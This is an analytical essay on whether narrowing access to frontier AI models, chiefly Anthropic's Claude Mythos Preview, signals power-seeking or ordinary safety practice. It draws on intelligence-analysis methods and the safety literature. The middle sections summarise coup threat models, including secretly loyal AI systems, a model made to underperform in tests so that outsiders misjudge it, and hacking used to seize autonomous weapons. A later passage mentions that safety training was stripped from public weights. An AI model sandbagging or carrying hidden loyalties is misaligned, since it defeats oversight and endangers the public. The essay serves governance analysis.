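# Telling control-seeking from safety practice when both narrow access to frontier AI

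## Why restricted access to frontier AI is hard to read

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build frontier models, and governments with authority over those companies, sometimes narrow access to a model by letting fewer people use it or reducing what users can do with it. A company or government that does this is a restrictor. Restrictors usually give safety as their reason, but some observers suspect control-seeking, meaning that the restrictor narrows access to gain or keep power over others, whatever reason it gives.

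On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, instead offering it to roughly 50 organisations for defensive security work. The decision drew both interpretations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, attributes the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

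In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted the security reason for the restriction on the day it was announced. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that shrinking access concentrates control over AI in a few powerful firms and reduces transparency, competition and the agency of ordinary users. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described the decision as evidence of seriousness, but also said it left a private company to choose alone which critical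 infrastructure got defended first.

These writers agree on the facts. The critics among them object to where power ends up, but they do not allege bad faith. The Stimson Center granted that a temporary restriction may have been right for this model. Whether a restrictor wants power to end up there is a separate question, and outsiders often have little evidence about it beyond the restriction itself.

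### The ways access narrows

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three parts: which aspect of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which group gets it. The most important aspect is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever holds them can run and modify the model. A developer can close a chat service overnight, but once it publishes the weights, copies spread and nobody can recall them. According to the paper, too little caution raises the risk of harm, while too much can centralise power or stifle research.

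Safety-minded developers narrow access in several ways. One is staged release, which means giving a model to successively larger groups, with checks between stages. Anthropic planned something similar for a class of models. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but hoped to let users deploy models of that class at scale once it had developed safeguards, which it would first refine on a less risky model.

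Capability gating means blocking dangerous functions for most users and opening them to vetted ones. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and the company admitted that some legitimate scientific work would be rerouted too. By October Anthropic had sorted security professionals into three tiers of access.

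Weight security covers measures against the theft or misuse of model weights, including limits on which staff can reach them. It is the least visible way to narrow access because it happens inside the company. A rule that only a dozen engineers may access the weights looks the same from outside whether the company fears foreign spies or employees who might object to its plans.

Any of these measures can produce exclusive access, where one person or small group can use capabilities that nobody else can. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic later described heavy internal use for coding and data generation. The main worry about exclusive access is that a small group might use it to seize power.

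### What an early-warning indicator is for

An early-warning indicator is an observable fact that lets people act before the event they fear. Inferring intent from such facts was difficult long before AI. During the Cold War, the National Indications Center, a US intelligence office, kept a list of 123 types of action that a Soviet-bloc or Chinese government might take if it meant to wage war. Ramsey and Boerner explained in *A Study in Indications Methodology* why the list was needed. Detection devices could raise the alarm only after an attack had begun, which left a few hours at most, so earlier warning depended on estimating the enemy's intentions from its actions. People who worry about concentrated power over AI reason similarly, because a warning is of little use once someone has used exclusive access against everyone else.

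Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for analysts, strictly defines the indicators of an event as conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without it. A good indicator is also observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Narrowing access is easy to observe, at least when announced, which probably explains much of its appeal as a sign. But it does badly on uniqueness, because both control-seeking and safety practice can lead to it.

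### The confounding problem

A developer may restrict access to a frontier model because the model is dangerous, whether or not the developer is also seeking control. The model's danger is therefore a confounder when narrow access is read as a sign of control-seeking.

Someone who wants to prevent harm will restrict access to a dangerous model because wide access would let people misuse it. Someone who wants power also has a reason to restrict it, because a capability that would do great damage in many hands gives a great advantage to its only holder. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that releasing the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software, and that Anthropic could, in theory, have used those ways in itself. Both motives therefore lead to restricted access, and they do so most reliably when the model is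 most dangerous, which is when an observer would most like to know the motive.

Across many cases of restricted access, the tightest restrictions might well coincide with the largest advantages to the restrictor. That correlation would appear even if safety were the only motive every time, because more dangerous capabilities both call for tighter restrictions and make exclusive control more valuable. The value of exclusive control gives observers some reason for vigilance, but that reason comes from the capability and existed before the restrictor announced any limit.

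Medicine has a close statistical parallel, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug to patients who seem to need it, and these patients tend to be sicker and more likely to die. Anyone who only compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not may wrongly conclude that the drug kills.

Suppose doctors give a drug to 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients and 200 of 1,000 mildly ill patients. Among the severely ill, 20% of the treated patients die and 30% of the untreated. Among the mildly ill, 1% of the treated die and 2% of the untreated. The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But when the groups are combined, 162 of the 1,000 treated patients die, compared with 76 of the 1,000 untreated, so the drug appears to more than double the risk of death.

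The parallel is imperfect, because an epidemiologist studies what a drug does, while an observer of AI companies is trying to work out why a company restricts access. But the causal structure is similar. Severe illness leads doctors to prescribe a drug and also makes death more likely. In the same way, a dangerous model gives a company a reason to restrict access and also tempts it to hold power.

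Epidemiologists can separate a drug's effects from those of the illness it treats by assigning the drug at random or by comparing patients who are equally ill. Nobody can randomly assign restrictions on frontier models, but researchers can compare restrictions on equally dangerous models. A developer that withheld a weak model and called it dangerous would then stand out.

That comparison needs a trustworthy measure of danger, but whoever restricts access produces most of the evidence and decides who can see it. Schneier on Security complained that Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview's successes without disclosing how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. It also reported that the security firm Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. The complaint is reasonable but not entirely right, because Anthropic gave the model to outside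 groups, including government organisations, for testing before announcing it.

### Diagnostic evidence and the likelihood ratio

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. His example, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because so many illnesses cause it. Heuer thought that analysts routinely overlook whether evidence is diagnostic because they pick a favourite explanation, gather facts that agree with it, and never ask whether the same facts agree with its rivals.

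Heuer's remedy is a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works row by row, judging how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Pherson Associates, the firm of Heuer's later co-author Randolph Pherson, adapted the procedure for warning signs in a method called the Indicators Validator. The analyst lists mutually exclusive scenarios, rates each indicator from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" to appear under each one, and discards indicators with few "unlikely" ratings.

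Applied to AI, the matrix has one column for control-seeking and one for safety practice. Narrow access to a dangerous model is highly likely under both, so an analyst who follows the method discards it as evidence. The technique's value is uncertain, because Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the American agencies do not systematically evaluate such methods. But its logic is ordinary probability, which does not depend on the agencies' record.

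Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, expressed that logic in a formula for CIA analysts. Start with the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence, P. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, L, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The product is the revised odds:

R = P × L

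The likelihood ratio L is the probability of narrowing access under control-seeking divided by its probability under safety practice. If L is 1, an observer learns nothing about motive from the narrowing.

Zlotnick's example concerns troops moving towards a border. If such a move is twice as likely before a war as otherwise, L is 2 and the odds of war double. Late in a crisis, after threats and military alerts, an analyst will already have concluded that the big power is at least applying heavy pressure. Troops at the border fit heavy pressure almost as well as they fit invasion, so L drops to about 1. Knowing that a model is dangerous lowers L in the same way, because a safety-minded company would be expected to withhold a dangerous model but not a harmless one.

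The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 2% of the developers who hold a dangerous frontier model are control-seeking and the other 98% are safety-minded. Suppose too that 95% of the control-seeking developers narrow access, and 85% of the safety-minded ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, about 0.0204; multiplied by 1.12 they become about 0.0228, which corresponds to a probability of 2.2%. Counting 1,000 imaginary developers gives the same answer:

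| | Narrow access | Leave access open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-seeking | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Safety-minded | 833 | 147 | 980 |
| All developers | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |
| Share control-seeking | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

On these figures, seeing narrow access raises an observer's probability of control-seeking from 2% to 2.2%. Seeing open access is more informative, since it cuts that probability to about a third of its starting value, but nobody raises an alarm about open access.

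Restricted access is equally weak evidence of control-seeking whatever the observer's prior. Someone who starts at 50% ends at about 53%, so a trusting observer and a suspicious one can see the same restriction and still disagree almost as much as before. Moving from 2% to even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 49.

Repeated narrowing also helps less than it seems to. Ten narrowings would raise the probability from 2% to about 5.8% if each counted as independent evidence, but a single line of dangerous models can prompt all ten, in which case they are hardly independent. Zlotnick had the same problem with successive reports in a crisis.

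The 85% figure affects the result most. If safety-minded developers narrowed access to dangerous models only 30% of the time, the ratio would be about 3.2 and the probability would reach 6%. How strong a warning sign narrowing is therefore depends largely on how common it is among people who aren't seeking power.

The calculation also leaves out motives other than safety and control, such as commercial ones. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who attribute Anthropic's alarming announcements to marketing. Whoever restricts access can have several motives at once, and a commercial motive would make restriction likely without revealing much about the other two.

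Cold War analysts partly dealt with weak signs by reading several together. In Ramsey and Boerner's experiment, five people with experience of warning work scored how strongly each of 28 indicators supported each of seven hypotheses, and the researchers then compared the average scores for eight of the indicators. Limited war and guerrilla war produced nearly the same pattern, while premeditated surprise attack had a distinct one. Some indicators were ambiguous on their own. For instance, new cipher systems might be preparation for a surprise attack, but they had several other possible explanations.

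For AI restrictions, the most promising additional signs are procedural, such as how a restrictor decides on, publishes, reviews or ends a restriction, rather than how many people it excludes. For example, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. Whether this should raise or lower suspicion depends on how often control-seeking and safety-motivated restrictors each go beyond their own rules, which nobody has counted.

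Procedural features, unlike danger, can be mimicked. Pherson Associates warned that targets learn an analyst's indicators and adapt. In the same way, a control-seeking restrictor can adopt the procedures that people expect of a safety-minded one. The easier this is, the closer the likelihood ratio of those procedures falls to 1.

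## The view that narrowing access is itself a warning sign

An observer who cannot tell why a company restricts a model may still have good reason to worry about the restriction. The most detailed case for worrying is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which they said were far beyond anything then available. Exclusive access to such systems is one of three dangers they describe, along with AI workforces that openly obey a single leader and AI systems secretly loyal to someone.

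### What has stopped coups

Coup plotters have always needed other people's help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and his co-authors think this is because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why those expectations matter. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side without a bloodbath, so each acts on what he thinks the others will do. Plotters with a tenth of the army can win if they capture the radio station and announce their victory, and nobody contradicts them. In a settled democracy, this protects the government, because anyone tempted to rebel expects the others to arrest him. Even successful plotters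 need a society that keeps working. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

In what Davidson calls an executive coup, an elected leader dismantles the limits on his own power. He too needs officials and supporters to carry out his orders, and he has to offer them a justification they can accept.

### How exclusive access would remove those checks

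If everyone had equally capable AI, rival groups could still keep one another in check. In Forethought's account, the danger comes from the gap between whoever holds the best systems and everyone else, and it takes a different form for each capability.

Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into a state's autonomous weapons, disable some of them and command the rest, without any soldier's agreement. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the weapons, because they might well share flaws. The hacker could also break into military communications and convince every officer that the coup had already succeeded, which would be more thorough than seizing a radio station for the same purpose.

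Military research would matter even if the army had no autonomous weapons to hack. A private army now takes a long time to build and is almost impossible to hide, because it needs many workers and any of them may talk. The report suggests that AI from one project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Automated factories could then make the weapons without human workers who might object.

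A head of state with sole use of superhuman strategic advice could win elections by large margins, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and remove checks while keeping plausible deniability. Soldiers would not need to take part, and there might be no single moment when anyone could say a coup had happened. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed would still work with vast, fast AI workforces.

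AI research is a way to get the other advantages. An executive with exclusive use of AI systems that do research could have them strip the safeguards from a new model or give it a secret loyalty, without asking human engineers who might refuse. He could also have the model deliberately underperform in tests, so that outsiders would not know how far behind they were.

### How access would become exclusive

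Davidson and his co-authors expect power to concentrate both between AI projects and within them. They say the number of frontier projects may shrink because training costs keep rising, and cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might pull away from the rest, and a government might merge several projects to keep the technology from terrorists or rival states. A project with a large lead could prolong it by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

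In 2025, many employees at the companies could use the most capable models with few safeguards, some months before the public got more restricted versions. The report predicts that companies will limit even their own staff's access to dangerous capabilities, and that AI will replace many of the researchers who now need access. But these limits may not bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either.

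On this account, the safety reasons for narrowing access can be true and the danger still real. The report predicts that projects will keep their most powerful capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and counts this among the causes of the danger. In one of its scenarios, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, a policy every official involved could have sincerely supported. A few senior officials, including the president, keep the best hacking tools. When the legislature later opposes him, the president uses those tools against the army's own machines, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

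Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview partly fits the prediction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that no regulator forced the company to hold the model back, and that its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months. Anthropic therefore withheld a capability it could have sold, despite having strong competitors and eager customers. But it did not keep exclusive access. It shared the model with outside defenders, and Forethought itself recommends giving hacking capabilities to such groups first.

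On AXRP, Davidson also said it was "a lot less clear" that a president could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone than with an army of loyal machines. He thought a president would mainly use it for advice on how to get loyal systems into the army and the government. Going straight from exclusive access to a coup would take something like automated factories turning out new weapons, which depends on what he called the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. AI companies have exclusive access to their own models by default, but they would have to hide a secret loyalty from customers, employees and auditors, possibly for years. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up".

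### The critics who start from openness and competition

Other critics object to how restrictions affect everyone outside the company, an objection that doesn't depend on the risk of a coup. They make several claims, which need to be considered separately because each rests on different evidence.

The oldest argument for this view is that narrow access takes power from users. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023) opposed proposals to license the development of frontier models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote that people with the full model can study it, modify it and use it to build better ones, while everyone else gets a limited service. He added that governments would know less than the companies they were trying to regulate. The Stimson Center made a similar complaint about the restrictions of 2026, which let companies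 decide who may use a model and what answers they receive. It also said that countries that rely on American models now know that Washington can cut them off.

This loss is visible without guessing at anyone's motives. How much it matters depends on how long it lasts, and the critics' evidence supports both sides. The Stimson Center argues that restrictions can't work for long, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by six to nine months. If so, restrictions can't disempower users for long either, and an exclusive holder's advantage expires within a year. Davidson and his co-authors would reply that once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could amount to an enormous lead. This disagreement is about the pace of progress and doesn't depend on whether the restrictor is sincere.

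Another argument is that narrow access reduces scrutiny of AI. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes this case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written in June 2026. He accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he thinks this is a reason for more researchers to study the most capable models, because safety depends on people finding and correcting errors. He complains that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly use the systems that grew out of that work.

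His examples are medicine and aviation, which improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. That seems right, but both fields publish their failures while restricting who may prescribe a drug or fly an airliner. So narrowing access to a model need not reduce scrutiny much if the developer publishes its evidence and lets independent researchers test the model, but it reduces scrutiny a great deal if the developer does neither.

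The last claim is that restrictions set a dangerous precedent. The Stimson Center warned that companies less friendly than Anthropic could use the same practice to control access to AI and the answers people get from it. Konwinski cites a policy, adopted by Anthropic in June 2026 and soon reversed, that let the company silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. He objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. In 2023, Howard worried that a board with the power to license frontier models might become the most powerful body in the world. Three years later, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised the White House for intervening over Mythos without specific legal authority, and quoted the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

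If a precedent makes restriction normal among safety-minded developers, narrowing access becomes weaker evidence of control-seeking, which supporters of the precedent claim don't mention. Each well-founded restriction makes a later, badly motivated one a little harder to notice.

### A sign of capacity or a sign of intention

People who see narrowing access as a warning sign have a good reply to the confounding objection. They want to know whether anyone has acquired the means to dominate others, whatever the motive. If a safety-minded company ends up with a capability that nobody else can use, the warning was correct. The model's danger is then part of what they want to detect rather than a confounder.

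*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for such concentration. AI must first enable someone to acquire power, which can happen through unequal access to the best models. That person must then use the power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched. Narrow access bears on the first condition but doesn't settle whether the other two are met.

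There are several reasons to worry about the first condition before anyone has met the others. Davidson and his co-authors think that many of the people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they were in a position to succeed. Their intention would come after the capacity, so an observer who waited for signs of bad intent would start too late. Howard adds that the people in charge change, and that those who want power and can't get a model will try to get senior jobs at the organisations that have one, or in the government departments that oversee them. Konwinski argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", because incentives are producing concentration without anyone having designed it.

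Forethought applies the same principle to factories. It calls for oversight of any plant that makes general-purpose robots and could quickly and discreetly switch to making autonomous weapons, whatever the owner intends. Its point is about machinery, but the reasoning also applies fairly easily to models.

The reply answers the statistical objection, but it gives up most of what people want from a warning sign, which is help deciding which cases to pursue. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary developers with dangerous models, 852 narrowed access and 19 of those were control-seeking. As a sign of control-seeking, narrowed access is therefore correct about 2% of the time. As a sign of capacity, it is correct in all 852 cases if each restriction leaves the developer with something nobody else can use. But if courts, legislators and campaigners have the time and money to contest only 50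 restrictions, knowing that all 852 developers have this capacity does not help them choose. If they choose at random, they can expect to pick about one of the 19 control-seekers.

They could try to resist every restriction, but some restrictions really do keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. Howard is close to accepting the loss of that protection. He believes that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that a society with broad access would defend itself better than one that relied on a few companies. Someone who agrees with him doesn't need to tell good restrictions from bad ones. Resisting every restriction is harder to justify for Konwinski, who takes the risks of misuse seriously, and for the Stimson Center, which concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

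Narrowing is also a poor measure of capacity. The announcement of Mythos Preview caused the alarm, yet it widened access to a model that Anthropic's staff had already been using for six weeks. A developer that kept a stronger model secret would have a greater advantage and cause no alarm. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote their paper, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

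The capacity reading supports permanent oversight of anyone who holds a dangerous model, with more oversight where the holder's lead is longer or fewer people share the access. That oversight would have to begin when the capability exists, before anyone decides whom to exclude, so narrowing access would not trigger it. Deciding which restrictions to resist requires knowing something more about each restriction. In Forethought's account, the most useful thing to know is whether a restriction binds the people who impose it, because protecting the public from a dangerous model does not require giving the chief executive unmonitored use of it.

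## The view that safety practice narrows access by design

Safety researchers were recommending narrow access to dangerous AI models well before anyone had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their advice is the basis of the main objection to treating narrow access as a warning sign of control-seeking. A developer who follows the advice will always show this sign, whatever its ambitions, because the precaution consists of keeping most people out.

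The main texts date from 2022 and 2023, so their authors can't have invented these reasons to excuse the restrictions of 2026. A sound reason can still be convenient, but the objection is only that the reason is good enough to make sincere developers behave in the way that worries observers.

### Staged release and the publication of weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six ways to handle access to an AI model, whereas debates about release often assume that a model is either open or closed. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, release it in stages, let people use it through a web page, offer access through an API (which lets customers' own software send requests to the model), let people download the weights, or publish everything, including the training data. The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study the model and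 the less the developer can control what they do with it. Solaiman listed the concentration of power first among the things a developer should consider, so the safety literature did not overlook that risk.

In a staged release, the developer moves along this gradient with pauses. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the developer puts a small model behind an API, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what it can and then offers a larger one. The pauses also help the developer decide whether to publish the weights. If it has to add many safeguards between stages, it should expect problems if it publishes them, because people who hold the weights can remove those safeguards. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, has listed compulsory staged release among the policies a government could adopt.

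The first stage excludes nearly everyone, including rivals, ordinary customers and most researchers. For a model that finds flaws in software, this exclusion gives defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw can attack with it the same day, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. If attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, the attackers will often be faster.

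The delay also matters because nobody can recall published weights. Seger and colleagues point out that if a published model has a dangerous flaw, the developer can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that a safety test of the original model is a poor guide to versions other people make from it. Kembery and colleagues add that attackers might use old, unprotected models to help break newer models' safeguards.

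Even a developer who thinks a model is probably safe therefore has a reason to start with a small group, since it loses some time and customers by waiting but can't undo a mistaken publication. So the objection also applies to models whose danger is only suspected, and an observer can't treat a restriction as insincere just because the feared harm never appeared.

In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by letting people use the model on the company's servers, intending to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began, which ended the staged release. She concluded that developers need protection against leaks during the early stages, so a staged release depends on weight security.

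Advocates of the delay admit that it has drawbacks. Seger and colleagues note that a developer who pauses can lose customers to competitors, unless regulation makes the whole industry pause, and that people who would benefit from the model have to wait. Solaiman found no agreed length for the pauses, though she thought serious research on social effects generally took weeks or months and sometimes years.

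### Capability gating

Gating depends on a distinction that Shevlane (2022) drew in *Structured Access* between a model as information and a model as a tool. The weights are a file that people can copy, but a developer can keep the file and still let people use the model. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Structured access needs two kinds of controls. Some determine who may use the model and for what, and others stop users from modifying or reproducing it, because doing so would remove the controls on use.

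Developers have tried to limit misuse by publishing a model while leaving out something needed to run it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane thinks this was bound to fail, because the model was useless without the code but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. On this view, a developer can't allow only the good uses by choosing what information to publish, so it has to control how the model is used.

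The first step is to vet uses and users. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into those it allowed, such as picking keywords out of a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Seger and colleagues recommend what banks call know-your-customer checks for anyone who receives parts of a model directly. The developer would record what each recipient wants to do, what they have done before and who funds them. Companies that print DNA to order also screen requests, because a customer could use the material in a weapon.

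Vetting is necessary because a dangerous request and a useful one can be identical. As Forethought notes, a defender has to find a vulnerability before patching it, so it is hard to train a model to help with defence but not attack. A filter that checks only the request must either block the defender or let the attacker through. The developer can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking and what they do afterwards, so access has to be limited to a group small enough to check.

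After vetting users, the developer monitors what they do. It can log requests, limit their number and look for patterns across them. This is partly a check on the vetted users, because a security specialist with legitimate access could keep a flaw secret and exploit it. The developer can withdraw access from a user who abuses it, or withdraw a function from all users if it turns out to be more harmful than expected. Toh and Jain give the example of researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service. A developer can detect that kind of attack and close the account, but it can't detect or stop the same attack by someone who has downloaded the weights.

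Gating works badly for models that users can download. Solaiman observed that members of a research community share things, so approved users may pass on weights, lend their passwords or show a colleague the screen. She still thought gating was worth doing because it creates some obstacle. Gating is much more effective when the model stays on the developer's servers, but then the developer controls every user's access.

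Shevlane anticipated the complaint that this centralises power. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and companies would then have to apply them, as shops have to apply the law on selling alcohol to children. He also questioned whether open release spreads power at all. Publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The weak also don't always gain most from a tool that everyone can have. For example, a boss can put an employee under AI surveillance, but not the other way round.

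This is a good reply to the claim that openness always equalises power. It is less effective against the worry about particular companies, because Shevlane concedes that, in practice, structured access gives power to the developer until someone builds the wider system of rules around it. He also acknowledges that OpenAI restricted GPT-3 partly for commercial reasons. The argument shows that an honest developer would restrict access to a dangerous capability, but not how many of the developers who do so are honest.

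### Weight security

Theft of the weights defeats both staged release and gating, since the thief gets the same permanent copy that publication would have given. The main reference on preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American policy research organisation. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm run by one of the co-authors, the researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer and judged which kinds of attacker could manage each one. The attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations.

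Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels according to the attacker that a developer could withstand. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the scale. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can resist criminal syndicates or its own disloyal staff, and one at level 5 can resist a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker guessed that most of the leading companies were completing level 2 and moving into level 3, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. If that estimate is roughly right, companies that take the scale seriously still need to narrow internal access considerably.

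Every person with access to the weights gives attackers another way to reach them. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or steal a password without the employee knowing. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter about the report, therefore advised developers to authorise fewer people to access weights and to set up programmes against insider threats.

To illustrate why the number of authorised people matters, suppose that each one independently has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or having them stolen through their access. With 1,000 authorised people, the chance of a theft within a year is about 63%. With 50 people it is about 5%, and with 10 it is about 1%. A developer that cuts its list from 1,000 to 10 has a strong security reason to do so, even if it trusts everyone it removes.

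Developers' published rules now plan for this kind of tightening as a response to danger. Toh and Jain describe the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and stricter limits on deployment. When a model crosses a threshold, a company that follows its framework will tighten security, and fewer employees may be able to access the weights. An outsider who learned of the change without knowing about the threshold might well find it sinister.

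RAND has since extended the approach from weights to the ideas behind them. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but the insights covered in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also reside in documents, conversations and people's heads. Someone can pass on a valuable insight in a few lines of code or a short chat. The recommended defence is compartmentalisation, which would limit knowledge of a complete insight to a small group and leave engineers knowing less about their colleagues' work. At the higher levels it requires isolated facilities, closer checks on staff and substantial limits on ordinary research.

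### The same advice in the literature on coups

Safety researchers recommend narrowing access, and so does Forethought, which made the most detailed case against exclusive access. Someone worried about coups therefore can't dismiss the recommendation just by saying that safety researchers underrate the political danger.

Forethought's plan would give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. They would start by securing the AI developers' own infrastructure, the armed forces and the bodies that oversee the developers, such as government departments and independent evaluators. Access would widen once they had patched the most important systems. Forethought would never release capabilities for military research to the public, but it wants several government bodies to supervise them.

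Forethought asks companies to tightly control who can alter a model or its weights, and to assign different stages of development to different teams. Staff could use models without safeguards only through a logged interface or with several people's permission. These measures guard against someone secretly making a model loyal to himself, but many would also keep out a foreign spy.

A developer who followed the advice on hacking exactly would exclude the public, its competitors and most businesses on the first day. Observers might treat that exclusion as a sign of a coming coup, even though the developer would be taking precautions against one.

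The two bodies of advice differ over how small the group with access may become. A safety researcher who thinks only about misuse by outsiders would count each person removed from that group as a gain. Forethought weighs the risk of a coup against the risk that terrorists or hostile states get the capability, and it strongly recommends against giving access to a single actor because it considers this so dangerous. It prefers to share a dangerous capability among several trusted groups, including auditors, government safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature. If nobody is supposed to have access, the safeguards have to be impossible to bypass, because otherwise one person might bypass them and gain sole access.

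Forethought and RAND also conflict over secrecy in AI research. Forethought wants employees and auditors to have the best AI research capabilities, and auditors to see the training data and ideally the code and its history, so that someone could notice a hidden loyalty. RAND's compartments leave fewer people who understand enough to notice one. Dividing the work among teams can serve both purposes if independent reviewers can still put the parts together. If only the leadership can do that, the company has protected its secrets from spies but made it easier for its own leaders to hide a plot.

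### What remains of the sign

Because of this overlap, a safety-minded developer is very likely to narrow access to a dangerous model, which limits how much narrowing can reveal about a developer's motives. The likelihood ratio is highest when every control-seeking developer narrows access, and even then it is only 1 divided by the share of safety-minded developers who do the same. The figures below assume this maximum and start from the earlier illustrative assumption that 2% of developers are control-seeking.

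| Share of safety-minded developers who narrow access | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of control-seeking after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 29% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 6.4% |
| 85% | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 2.0% |

The top row might describe a harmless model and the bottom row one that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Toh and Jain propose that access should become narrower and more conditional as capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. If the industry adopted this principle, developers would move steadily down the table as their models became more dangerous, and the ratio would approach 1.

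The ratio at the bottom of the table might even drop a little below 1, since some people who want control have reasons to publish. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer who releases weights can incorporate other people's improvements into its own products and hire from a community that already knows its tools. Someone who wanted to dominate the industry might choose openness for those reasons. Secrecy still seems more likely for capabilities that are valuable mainly because others lack them.

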